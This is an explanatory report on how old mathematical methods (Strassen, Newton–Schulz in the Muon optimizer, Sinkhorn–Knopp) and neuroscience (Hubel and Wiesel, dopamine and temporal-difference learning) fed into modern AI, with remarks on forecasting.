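Strassen's original scheme has small constants, but moving data is an obstacle. When a chip multiplies large matrices the ordinary way, it can use each number thousands of times after fetching it from memory, whereas in an addition it uses each number only once. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second in its matrix-multiplication units, but it can move only 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory. At *n* = 8,192, the ordinary method would take about 1.1 milliseconds at full speed. One level of Strassen's scheme saves an eighth of that, or 0.14 milliseconds. If its 18 block additions all go through main memory, they take about 0.54 milliseconds,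 nearly four times the time saved. The matrices would have to be about 32,000 on a side for the time saved to equal the time spent on additions.

Careful programming can reduce this overhead by doing the additions while the numbers are already on the chip. *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs* (Huang, Yu and van de Geijn, 2018) describes code that does this and runs up to 1.11 times as fast as Nvidia's own library, with gains starting at matrices about 1,500 on a side. The code used 32-bit numbers, though, which that chip's matrix units couldn't multiply. AI training relies on those units, and they multiply so fast that avoiding multiplications saves less time.

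Rounding error is a further problem. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, roughly the precision of the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, and take *A*₁₁ = 1,000, *A*₁₂ = 1, *B*₁₂ = 0 and *B*₂₂ = 1. The ordinary method gives the correct value of *C*₁₂, which is 1. Strassen's scheme first adds 1,000 and 1, which rounds to 1,000. Then *M*₃ is −1,000 and *M*₅ is 1,000, so *C*₁₂ comes out as 0. Real matrices rarely cause errors this severe, but the errors build up with each level of the scheme, and designers of AI chips keep moving to shorter numbers, which have less precision to absorb them.

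AI systems have found some better schemes for small matrices. Two levels of Strassen's scheme multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi et al., 2022) presented DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which reduced this to 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. When the researchers rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed on a particular chip, it found methods for large matrices that DeepMind reported were 10 to 20 percent faster on that chip than the usual ones. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications for complex numbers, and Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon found a version that also works for real numbers. Used recursively, a 48-multiplication scheme gives an exponent of about 2.79, slightly better than Strassen's, but it has the same problems with memory and rounding.

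AlphaEvolve has made AI training faster by improving how chips divide up large matrices. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, and a matrix-multiplication kernel has to cut large matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that the system found better rules for choosing the tiles in a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. This made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The kernel still does the ordinary *n*³ multiplications but wastes less time between them.

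The November result doesn't rule out a practical algorithm with a low exponent, but it limits how many multiplications one could save. At *n* = 10,000, the bound for particular sizes is 5 × 10⁸ multiplications, so any exact method needs at least a two-thousandth of the ordinary number. AI developers also have options that the theorem doesn't cover, since a neural network can tolerate approximate products and skip some altogether.

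### Muon: an old iteration in a new optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. For most of the past decade, people usually used Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale the step for each weight separately according to the recent size of its gradient. In late 2024, the programmer Keller Jordan and several collaborators introduced Muon, which treats each layer's weights together as a matrix.

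The gradient for a weight matrix is a matrix of the same shape. Any matrix stretches space by different amounts in different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. In neural network updates, a few singular values tend to be much larger than the rest, so each training step changes the layer mainly in a few directions. Muon averages recent gradients, keeps the directions of the resulting matrix, and sets all its singular values to roughly 1. Jordan's group guessed that this helps because the neglected directions also matter for learning, but nobody has fully explained why it works.

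The textbook way to do this is to compute the singular values and directions explicitly, but that is slow on graphics processors. Muon uses a Newton–Schulz iteration. In its simplest form, one scales the matrix *X* so that no singular value is above 1 and then repeats

*X* ← 1.5 *X* − 0.5 *X Xᵀ X*

where *Xᵀ* is *X* with its rows and columns exchanged. The directions stay as they were, and each singular value *s* changes by the rule

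*s* → 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³

A value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, then 0.975, while a value of 1 stays at 1. Very small values take longer because each step multiplies them by only about 1.5, so 0.01 needs ten steps to pass 0.5. Jordan's group therefore used a rule with a fifth-power term, 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵, which more than triples small values at each step. Five steps take 0.01 to about 0.70. The values never settle at exactly 1, but training turned out to work without that.

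All of this consists of matrix multiplications and additions, works with 16-bit numbers, and adds little computation. For a square weight matrix with *m* rows, the five steps take about 30*m*³ operations, while the forward and backward passes take about 6*m*² for each token, or piece of text, in the batch. With *m* = 4,096 and a batch of four million tokens, Muon adds about half a percent to the number of operations.

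Günther Schulz published an iteration of this family for inverting matrices in 1933, and *An Iterative Algorithm for Computing the Best Estimate of an Orthogonal Matrix* (Björck and Bowie, 1971) used it for essentially the job it does in Muon. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested it for training neural networks in 2024, 53 years later. David Carlson and colleagues had already tried evening out the singular values of an update in 2015, but their approximation needed more computation and the idea didn't catch on. So the delay had little to do with mathematicians. Someone in AI had to want this operation and then find a form of it that graphics processors could run quickly.

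Researchers disagree about how much Muon helps. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon reached the same error as AdamW with about 52 percent of the training compute. They had to add weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, and adjust the step size to the shape of each matrix. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten other optimizers with AdamW after carefully tuning each one's settings. Methods that treat weights as matrices, including Muon, did best, but their advantage over AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

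The two groups tested models of broadly similar size, so size alone can't explain the gap. Wen and colleagues blame badly tuned baselines for many inflated claims, and found that changing a single setting in a common AdamW recipe could itself double the speed of training. Their lower figure seems safer for forecasting. Even a factor of 1.1 saves 9 percent of the compute, which matters on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. But if the advantage keeps shrinking as models grow, it may be smaller still for the largest ones.

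Developers of large models have adopted Muon anyway. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, with a version of Muon that also limits the numbers inside the attention layers, because those numbers had grown out of control in earlier Muon runs. Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V4, both Chinese models from 2026, were also trained with Muon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how they train their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether leading developers generally use Muon.

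### Sinkhorn–Knopp: keeping signals the same size

DeepSeek's V4 uses a second old method for a different purpose. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes from the first layer to the last. In 2024, researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which replace this single list with several and let the network learn at each layer how to mix them. This improved results, but the mixing can make training unstable. If each of 100 layers enlarges the signal by 5 percent, the signal grows 130-fold. At DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found growth peaking at about 3,000-fold in a model with 27 billion parameters.

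*mHC: Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* addresses this by requiring each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, which means that it has no negative entries and that every row and column adds up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. Multiplying two doubly stochastic matrices gives another one, so this limit holds for any number of layers.

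To get such a matrix, the program makes all entries positive, divides each row by its sum, divides each column by its sum, and repeats. Starting from

(4, 1)
(2, 3)

dividing by the row sums gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). Dividing by the column sums then gives (0.667, 0.25) and (0.333, 0.75). The rows no longer add up to exactly 1, but they are closer than before, and further rounds approach (0.71, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.71).

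Richard Sinkhorn proved in 1964 that this always works for positive matrices, and he and Paul Knopp extended the theorem in 1967. A telephone engineer named Kruithof had already used the procedure in 1937 to forecast traffic between exchanges. Machine-learning researchers began using it around 2013 to compare probability distributions, so it was familiar when DeepSeek needed it. DeepSeek runs 20 rounds, which leaves the sums slightly off, but the largest amplification still fell from about 3,000 to about 1.6. With four streams, the whole design added 6.7 percent to training time.

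Unlike Newton–Schulz, these rounds involve no matrix multiplication. They are fast instead because with four streams the matrix has only 16 entries, so the chip can do all 20 rounds without going back to main memory. Each round consists of sums and divisions, so backpropagation can run through them.

### More arithmetic can be cheaper

AI developers use Muon, which adds multiplications, but not Strassen's scheme, which reduces their number. Muon's extra work is the kind that AI chips do fastest, while Strassen's scheme replaces some of that work with additions, which keep the chip waiting for data.

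The proof that ω = 9/4 will hold on any future machine, but it may never affect the cost of AI. Strassen's scheme could become useful if chip designers made data movement much more efficient relative to multiplication. Muon's advantage depends on fast matrix multiplication and on an AI paradigm that trains weight matrices with gradients, so it could disappear if either did.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, would have been a misleading indicator for forecasters. It fell by more in the autumn of 2026 than in the previous 39 years, with no effect on the price of training. Forecasters watching for new results in numerical analysis would not have predicted Muon either, because the iteration it uses was published in 1971.

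## The visual cortex and image-recognition networks

The mathematics used to train neural networks came mostly from engineers and numerical analysts, but the networks themselves go back to descriptions of the brain. Image recognition is the best-known example of neuroscience helping AI, and the easiest to check, because both the original experiments and the later networks are well documented.

### From neurons to adjustable weights

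In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts modelled the neuron as a switch. In their model, a neuron either fires or doesn't. It fires when at least a fixed number of its excitatory inputs are active at once, unless an inhibitory input is also active. Signals are delayed only at the junctions between neurons, and the connections never change. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "A and B" if it needs both to fire, and "A or B" if it needs only one. With one excitatory and one inhibitory input, it computes "A and not B". By joining such neurons, McCulloch and Pitts could design networks for a wide range of logical statements. One of their examples reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for only a moment.

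McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons were more complicated, and denied that their formal networks were "a factual explanation" of learning. They simplified the neuron to make the logic work. Their 1943 article also influenced ordinary computers. According to The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, an essay on the history of neuroscience and AI, the article was the only work that John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for the computer EDVAC.

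A network whose connections never change can't learn. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) also objected that designs based on logic needed exact wiring, whereas he believed that much of a brain's wiring is random at birth. His perceptron had a retina of light sensors, a layer of association units with random connections to the sensors, and a few response units. An association unit fired when its excitatory signals minus its inhibitory signals reached a threshold. Each association unit had a "value", the strength of its output signals, which increased when the unit was active during training. This made the same image more likely to produce the same response.

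Modern networks have a separate weight for each connection and set the weights with gradients, so little of Rosenblatt's learning rule is left. The Transmitter credits neuroscience with the more basic idea that learning consists of changing the strength of connections, which the psychologist Donald Hebb put forward in 1949. Transformers depend on this idea as much as perceptrons did, but it is very general. AI researchers had to give up the more specific claim that a neuron either fires or doesn't before they could use backpropagation.

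Rosenblatt also described a version with an extra layer, in which each unit received most of its inputs from one small area of the retina. He thought physiological evidence supported this arrangement and that it would help detect contours. An artificial network therefore already had local connections a year before the first of the experiments usually credited for them.

### Hubel and Wiesel's cats

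David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. For each cell, they mapped the receptive field, the region where light changes the cell's firing rate. At first they used round spots, which worked well for cells in the retina, but the cortical cells hardly responded. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, quotes Hubel's account of a day in 1958 when a cell suddenly "went off like a machine gun" as they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint line cast by the edge of the glass, not to the dot.

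Hubel and Wiesel published their first results in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959). In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they sorted 303 cells into two groups. The 233 simple cells responded to a line or edge with a particular orientation in a particular place. Light in one part of a simple cell's receptive field raised its firing rate and light in the adjacent part lowered it, so light over the whole field had almost no effect. Tilting the line by more than 5 or 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The 70 complex cells were equally selective for orientation, but they responded to a line anywhere within a larger area.

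Hubel and Wiesel suggested how complex cells might get their responses from simple ones. If many simple cells respond best to the same orientation but have fields at staggered positions, and all send signals to one complex cell, an edge with that orientation anywhere in the area will activate the complex cell. Repeating this step might explain how an animal recognises a shape wherever it appears, without thousands of cells for each shape, one for every position. They called these proposals "obviously tentative" because they had no direct evidence about how the cells were connected.

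### The neocognitron and weight sharing

Eighteen years later Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the proposal into a program. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network that alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. Each S-cell, modelled on simple cells, detects a feature in one place. Each C-cell, modelled on complex cells, responds if any of several neighbouring S-cells has detected the feature. Later layers detect combinations of features over wider areas. The network learned from repeated presentations of unlabelled patterns. After training, each pattern activated its own C-cell in the last layer. Fukushima reported that neither the pattern's position nor small changes in its shape or size affected this response.

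The neocognitron also used weight sharing. Fukushima arranged the S-cells in groups, and all the cells in a group had the same weights but responded to different parts of the image. Such a group does the same job as sliding a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image, which is an operation called convolution.

A simple filter has three rows, each containing the weights (−1, 0, 1). The program places it on a patch of image that is dark on the left and bright on the right, with brightness values of (1, 1, 9) in every row. Multiplying each weight by the matching brightness value and adding the products gives 8 for each row and 24 in total. On a patch where every value is 9, the total is 0. Like a simple cell, the filter responds to an edge of one orientation and ignores uniform light. The program repeats the calculation at every position and records the totals in a feature map,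 which shows where in the image such edges occur.

A 5×5 filter fits into a 32×32 image at 28 positions across and 28 down, so its feature map has 784 entries. The number of weights needed to compute 784 outputs depends on how the network is wired:

- If every output is connected to all 1,024 pixels, the network needs 802,816 weights.
- If every output is connected to its own 5×5 patch, with its own weights, the network needs 19,600.
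- If all the outputs share one filter, the network needs 25.

Local connections reduce the number of weights by a factor of 41, and sharing reduces it by a further factor of 784. Sharing also gives the network more examples to learn from, because each image contains 784 patches on which to adjust the same 25 weights. A filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect the same kind of edge anywhere in the image. Sharing doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, because the program still does 25 multiplications at each of the 784 positions.

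### From zip codes to ImageNet

Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs combined this kind of network with backpropagation. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun et al., 1989), they trained every layer from examples, whereas an earlier system had used fixed, hand-chosen weights in its first few layers. Their network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 adjustable weights, because many connections shared the same weight. They tested it on handwritten zip codes from the US Postal Service. When the network rejected about 9 percent of the digits as too uncertain, it misclassified 1 percent of the rest.

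The group justified the design by the needs of the task. Its 1989 journal article, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, argues that a network generalises much better when its architecture includes what engineers already know about the problem. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio justify sharing weights on the grounds that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in the others. They cite Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's 1986 work on backpropagation for this technique, rather than a study of the brain.

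Convolutional networks became dominant after the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network with about 60 million weights, trained on graphics cards. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and all five were wrong for 15.3 percent of photographs with their network, compared with 26.2 percent with the runner-up.

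Fifty years passed between the 1962 paper and the ImageNet result. It took 18 years for someone to turn the biology into a network like Fukushima's, and another nine to combine such a network with backpropagation. The remaining 23-year delay had little to do with neuroscience. Banks were already using convolutional networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but a network for ordinary photographs needed much more computing power and far more labelled images.

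### How closely the networks followed the biology

Gershman accepts that research on the visual system inspired convolutional networks, but argues that the networks contradicted the data from the beginning. Weight sharing assumes that all the units in a group have the same receptive field, shifted to different places. The receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel described in 1959 varied a great deal. Some had long, narrow centres, others had large ones, some were lopsided, and they ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Some cells responded to only one eye and others to both. Fukushima and his successors left out this variation. In Gershman's view, this departure from biology made the method practical, because sharing weights left so few of them to learn.

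The figures above support him, because the larger reduction comes from a feature the cortex lacks. Using identical weights at every position reduces the number of distinct weights by a factor of 784, compared with 41 for local connections, which the cortex does have.

But variation between cells is weaker evidence against weight sharing than Gershman suggests. A convolutional layer usually has many filters, which can all be different, so neighbouring cells could have different fields if the same mixture were repeated across the whole visual field. Hubel and Wiesel thought that the cortex did something like this, representing each small region once for each orientation. Gershman's conclusion still holds, but his best evidence is that receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze, because a systematic change with position is harder to reconcile with weight sharing. He cites a 1974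 study by Hubel and Wiesel for this finding and notes that Fukushima didn't cite it. Fukushima could have read the same thing in 1962, however, in one of the Hubel and Wiesel papers on which he based his network.

He also argues that people don't get principles from data alone. The cat experiments only partly support this. No theory led Hubel and Wiesel to try the edge of a slide. But the recordings did not contain the principle Fukushima used, which was to detect a feature and then pool the results over nearby positions. Hubel and Wiesel proposed it to explain the recordings, and Fukushima programmed their explanation, leaving out much of what they had measured. The explanation seems to have been Hubel and Wiesel's own, so neuroscience can give AI a useful theory as well as data.

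Gershman would rather use the brain to check algorithms that engineers have already invented. If neuroscientists then find evidence of an algorithm in the brain, he takes this as a sign that it is on the right track, at least for building humanlike intelligence. He considers such agreement neither necessary nor sufficient, but thinks it could help researchers choose between algorithms that do equally well on existing tests. Anyone who had judged convolutional networks mainly by this check would have underestimated them, because they match the brain only moderately well. Models based on Hubel and Wiesel's description account for surprisingly little of the activity in the visual cortex, and Gershman reports that more recent models do only slightly better than an untrained one.

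### The case for neuroscience

Hassabis et al. trace several parts of convolutional networks, including pooling, directly to recordings from the visual cortex, and the networks' many layers to the cortex's organisation. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI and say that Hubel and Wiesel's work inspired the networks behind AI's recent revolution. LeCun is one of the 27 authors, so a leading participant in this history endorses it.

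Without Hubel and Wiesel, AI researchers would probably still have had two of the main ingredients. Rosenblatt used local connections in 1958, and weight sharing has a simple engineering justification. The pattern of detecting and pooling features over several layers would have been harder to replace. An engineer might have found it by trial and error, but there were many other designs to try, and the 1962 paper gave Fukushima one that worked. If finding it had taken ten years longer, LeCun's digit reader might have appeared around 2000. The 2012 result still might not have come much later, because it also depended on faster processors and more data.

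Hassabis et al. also want to use the brain as a check, but they go further than Gershman by expecting extra effort on an algorithm to be worthwhile if it performs worse than hoped but is known to be central to how the brain works. The 1990s are a good test of this advice. Many machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks, but the layered visual system of animals was a reason to keep working on layered ones, and the people who did turned out to be right.

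The brain was a good guide to the overall layout of image-recognition networks, but following it when deciding how to set their weights would have done harm. Doing so would have counted against both weight sharing and backpropagation. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, calls backpropagation "famously biologically implausible". One reason is that the backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass, while synapses generally carry signals in only one direction.

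Etter, who favours drawing on neuroscience, acknowledges a long history of failed attempts. He suggests that the failures often reflect gaps in our understanding of the brain. This may be true, but it makes his position hard to test, because it lets him credit neuroscience with the successes without counting the failures against it.

Zador and colleagues admit that the guidance AI gets from neuroscience is often based on findings that are decades old, and that exchange between the fields is far less common than it once was. They see this as a missed opportunity and a reason to fund more joint research. For forecasters, the same facts suggest that recent progress in neuroscience is little help in predicting the next few years of AI, however much the field contributed in the past.

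### Vision transformers

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) removed most of the convolution from image recognition. They cut each image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, turned each patch into a list of numbers, and fed the lists to an ordinary transformer as if they were words. A 224×224-pixel image becomes 196 patches. From the first layer on, the network can combine information from any of the patches, however far apart, and it has to learn which ones are neighbours.

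How well this worked depended on the amount of training data. These are the percentages of ImageNet photographs that two sizes of vision transformer labelled correctly with a single guess:

| Images used for initial training | 86 million weights | 307 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9 | 76.5 |
| 14 million | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 303 million | 84.2 | 87.1 |

Trained on 1.3 million images, the transformers were a few percentage points behind convolutional networks of similar size, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. With 303 million images, an even larger transformer, the best that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained, reached 88.55 percent. A large convolutional network trained on the same images had reached 87.54 percent, using about four times as much computing time. Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that position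 doesn't matter much. These assumptions help when examples are scarce, but with enough examples a network can learn them, or something better, from the data.

The 2020 comparison used older convolutional designs, though many researchers concluded from it that convolutional networks couldn't compete at large scale. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presents an updated design that matched or beat transformers of similar size, even after training on a large dataset. For *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained a 2021 convolutional design on about four billion images. It reached 90.3 percent accuracy with 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips, and an extra technique in the final stage of training raised this to 90.4 percent. A vision transformer had reached 90.2 percent with an estimated 120,000 core-hours on the same kind of chip.

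The comparison is imperfect, because Smith and colleagues partly estimated the computing times and their network had been optimised for that chip. Still, it leaves little evidence that transformers are inherently better at recognising images. Smith and colleagues conclude that computing power and data matter more than the choice between sensible designs. Networks can also combine convolution and attention. The one described in *CoAtNet* (2021) reached 90.88 percent, a record at the time.

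Developers have mostly chosen transformers anyway. Smith and colleagues mention the practical advantage that similar components can handle both images and other kinds of data. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL (2025), which answers questions about pictures, takes them in through a vision transformer. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) replaced the convolutional network at its core with a transformer, but still uses convolution to compress images and to turn its results back into pixels. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) is a vision transformer with seven billion weights, and Meta also released smaller convolutional versions for devices with limited computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough about their leading models for outsiders to know how those models process images.

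### What is left of the cortical design

Weight sharing survived the change to transformers best, although it was the part that contradicted the biology. A vision transformer uses the same weights to process every patch. In the 86-million-weight model, the first step turns the 768 numbers in a patch (16 × 16 pixels in three colours) into another 768, which takes about 590,000 weights. Separate weights for each of the 196 patches would come to 116 million, more than the whole model has. The first step is a convolution, with a 16 × 16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time.

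The use of many layers has also survived, and later layers tend to combine information from wider areas, as in the cortex. But a plain vision transformer has no equivalent of Fukushima's C-cells, which pooled signals from small neighbourhoods.

The vision transformer does not fix local connections in advance, but training partly restores them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some parts of the early layers learned to draw mainly on nearby patches, as early convolutional layers do, while others drew on most of the image. The network also learned the rows and columns of the image from a simple numbering of the patches. In one test, its accuracy was 61.4 percent with no information about position, 64.2 percent with the numbering, and 64.0 percent with two-dimensional coordinates. Some engineers have since put fixed local connections back to save computation. In Qwen2.5-VL, all but four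 layers of the vision transformer limit each patch to a small window of the image.

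## Animal learning, dopamine and reinforcement learning

After image recognition, reinforcement learning is the most commonly cited example of the brain's influence on AI. Most of what AI took here came from psychologists who watched animals, and hardly any came from recordings of neurons. Hassabis et al. and Gershman disagree about how much neuroscience contributed, partly because they define it differently. Hassabis et al. count psychology as part of neuroscience, so they can credit neuroscience with reinforcement learning, while Gershman separates the two and concludes that biology played very little role.

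In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well things went. A reward doesn't include the right answer, unlike the labelled pictures that image-recognition networks usually learn from. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares a reward to a film critic's rating, since a critic can dislike a film without knowing what would have made it better.

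### Conditioning and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

In Ivan Pavlov's best-known experiment, dogs heard a buzzer some time before they got food, and eventually they salivated as soon as they heard it. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. An effect called blocking shows that repeated pairing with food is not always enough for an animal to learn. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a rat that has learned that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows every time. The rat still expects food after the light but learns nothing about the sound.

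In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this by proposing that animals learn only when something surprises them. For each cue that is present, their rule is

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*total)

where *V* is how much reward the cue predicts, *V*total is the sum of the predictions from all the cues present, *r* is the actual reward, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Once the light predicts a reward of 1, *V*total is 1 and so is *r*. The error is zero, and the sound's value stays at zero.

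Engineers already had this formula. Widrow and Hoff published it in 1960 as a way to train networks, as Sutton and Barto point out in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as a single moment, so it wrongly predicts the outcome of second-order conditioning. Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter now plays a tone before the light and gives no food. Animals start to respond to the tone. But under the rule, the light predicts 1 and the reward is 0, so the error is −1 and the tone should become a sign that no food is coming.

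### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning solves this by predicting all the reward still to come. The value of a moment is the expected sum

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The obvious way to learn this sum is to wait until all the rewards have arrived, which means remembering everything that happened on the way. But the sum is also equal to the next reward plus γ times the value of the next moment. A program can therefore use its own next prediction in place of the rewards it hasn't seen yet:

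δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + αδ

The TD error δ is positive when things turn out better than the program predicted a moment earlier, and negative when they turn out worse.

Suppose an animal hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting (γ = 1). The tone comes at random times, so we can keep the value of the moment before it at 0. On the first trial, the tone has no value, so the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the tone's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The tone now predicts juice, so there is also an error when it starts, 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

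| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | Tone's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.938 |

The error moves from the juice to the tone. If the experimenter leaves out the juice on the fifth trial, the error when the juice was due is 0 + 0 − 0.938 = −0.938.

Temporal-difference learning explains second-order conditioning. When a tone of value 0 leads to a light of value 1 and no food arrives, the error at the light is the reward plus the light's value minus the tone's value, or 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The tone therefore gains value although no food has followed it. In this simplest version of the method, value moves back through a longer chain by one event per trial.

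### From Thorndike's animals to the 1988 algorithm

Psychologists described learning by reward long before AI existed. Under Edward Thorndike's law of effect, as he worded it in 1911, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a situation where that action was followed by satisfaction. Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a computer in 1948, and Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a network that learned from reward in 1954. AI researchers then largely dropped the subject, and Barto thinks many of them did so without noticing. Widrow and Hoff, for example, described their method as trial and error, although it corrected the network by comparing its output with a known right answer. If Barto is right, confusion over the word "error" held the field back for some twenty years, and faster computers would not have cleared it up.

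Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, revived the idea with an odd hypothesis that every neuron is a hedonist that seeks its own kind of pleasure and avoids its own kind of pain. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of Massachusetts started a project to assess whether this hypothesis was new and worth pursuing. Andrew Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher, and Richard Sutton joined later as a graduate student. They studied the psychology of animal learning and the early history of AI, and concluded that the hypothesis was both new and worth pursuing.

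Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning presented a model driven by changes between successive predictions. In 1983, with Charles Anderson, they published a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. One part, the actor, chose which way to push, and another, the critic, predicted failure. The actor used changes in the critic's predictions to determine at once whether a push had helped. Sutton's 1988 paper separated the prediction method from the choice of actions and proved that in some cases the predictions converge on the right values. Sutton and Barto then applied the method to psychology again, most fully in a 1990 chapter. They described their new model of conditioning as a minor variant of the algorithm they had used for the pole.

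Gershman points out that Sutton and Barto had largely the same animal data in 1981 as in 1990, but had the TD algorithm only in the later work. This is good evidence that the data weren't enough to produce the algorithm. But the change was more gradual than those dates suggest. The 1981 model already learned from differences over time, an idea Sutton had been developing since 1978 by connecting Klopf's work to theories of animal learning. The model lacked a clear statement of what its predictions should estimate, which is the sum of future rewards. So it seems that psychology supplied a rough version of the rule, and engineering supplied the reason it works and the form in which it works well. Gershman's dates are compatible with Schultz and colleagues' statement that behavioural data originally inspired the algorithm, and with Hassabis et al.'s description of its development as "inextricably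 intertwined" with conditioning experiments.

Other people reached similar rules without studying animals. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted its score for a position toward its score for positions later in the game. Samuel didn't mention animal learning, and he apparently started from a suggestion by Claude Shannon about chess. Ian Witten submitted a paper in 1974 that included the simplest form of TD learning in a controller for machines. Sutton and Barto found it in 1981, while finishing their own work on pole balancing. The mathematician Richard Bellman had also based dynamic programming, his theory of sequential decisions, on the same relation between the value of one moment and the next. Barto was surprised that Samuel and Bellman, both active in the 1950s, had apparently never cited each other.

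AI would therefore probably have had TD learning by about 1990 even without research on animal conditioning. Psychology's contribution is clearer in the choice of problem. It gave Klopf, Sutton and Barto a reason to work on learning from reward when most AI researchers had moved on to other topics, and it is hard to tell how long the problem would otherwise have been neglected.

### What the algorithm did for neuroscience

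Barto writes that he and others developed the theory "in total absence of any knowledge" of how neurons that signal with the chemical dopamine behave. The key recordings of these neurons came from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in the late 1980s and the 1990s. A monkey got a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing rate dropped well below normal at the moment it was due.

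This is the pattern in the table, including the negative error. Schultz and colleagues proposed in 1997 that the neurons broadcast a TD error, which the brain uses to improve its predictions and choose actions. Read Montague recalled, in an article from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, that the first study on primates was rejected seven times before it appeared in 1996. The theory has since become one of the most influential in neuroscience.

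Neuroscience later borrowed a second idea from AI, distributional reinforcement learning, which AI researchers took up in the 2010s. Standard TD learning predicts the average reward, whereas distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole range of likely rewards. One method uses many predictors that give different weights to positive errors, when the reward is higher than predicted, and negative errors, when it is lower. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 with equal chances. A predictor that weights both errors equally settles at 0.5. One that triples its positive errors settles at 0.75, where upward steps of 3 × 0.25 balance downward steps of 0.75. Together, predictors with different weights describe the distribution. In deep networks, the change can double performance or better.

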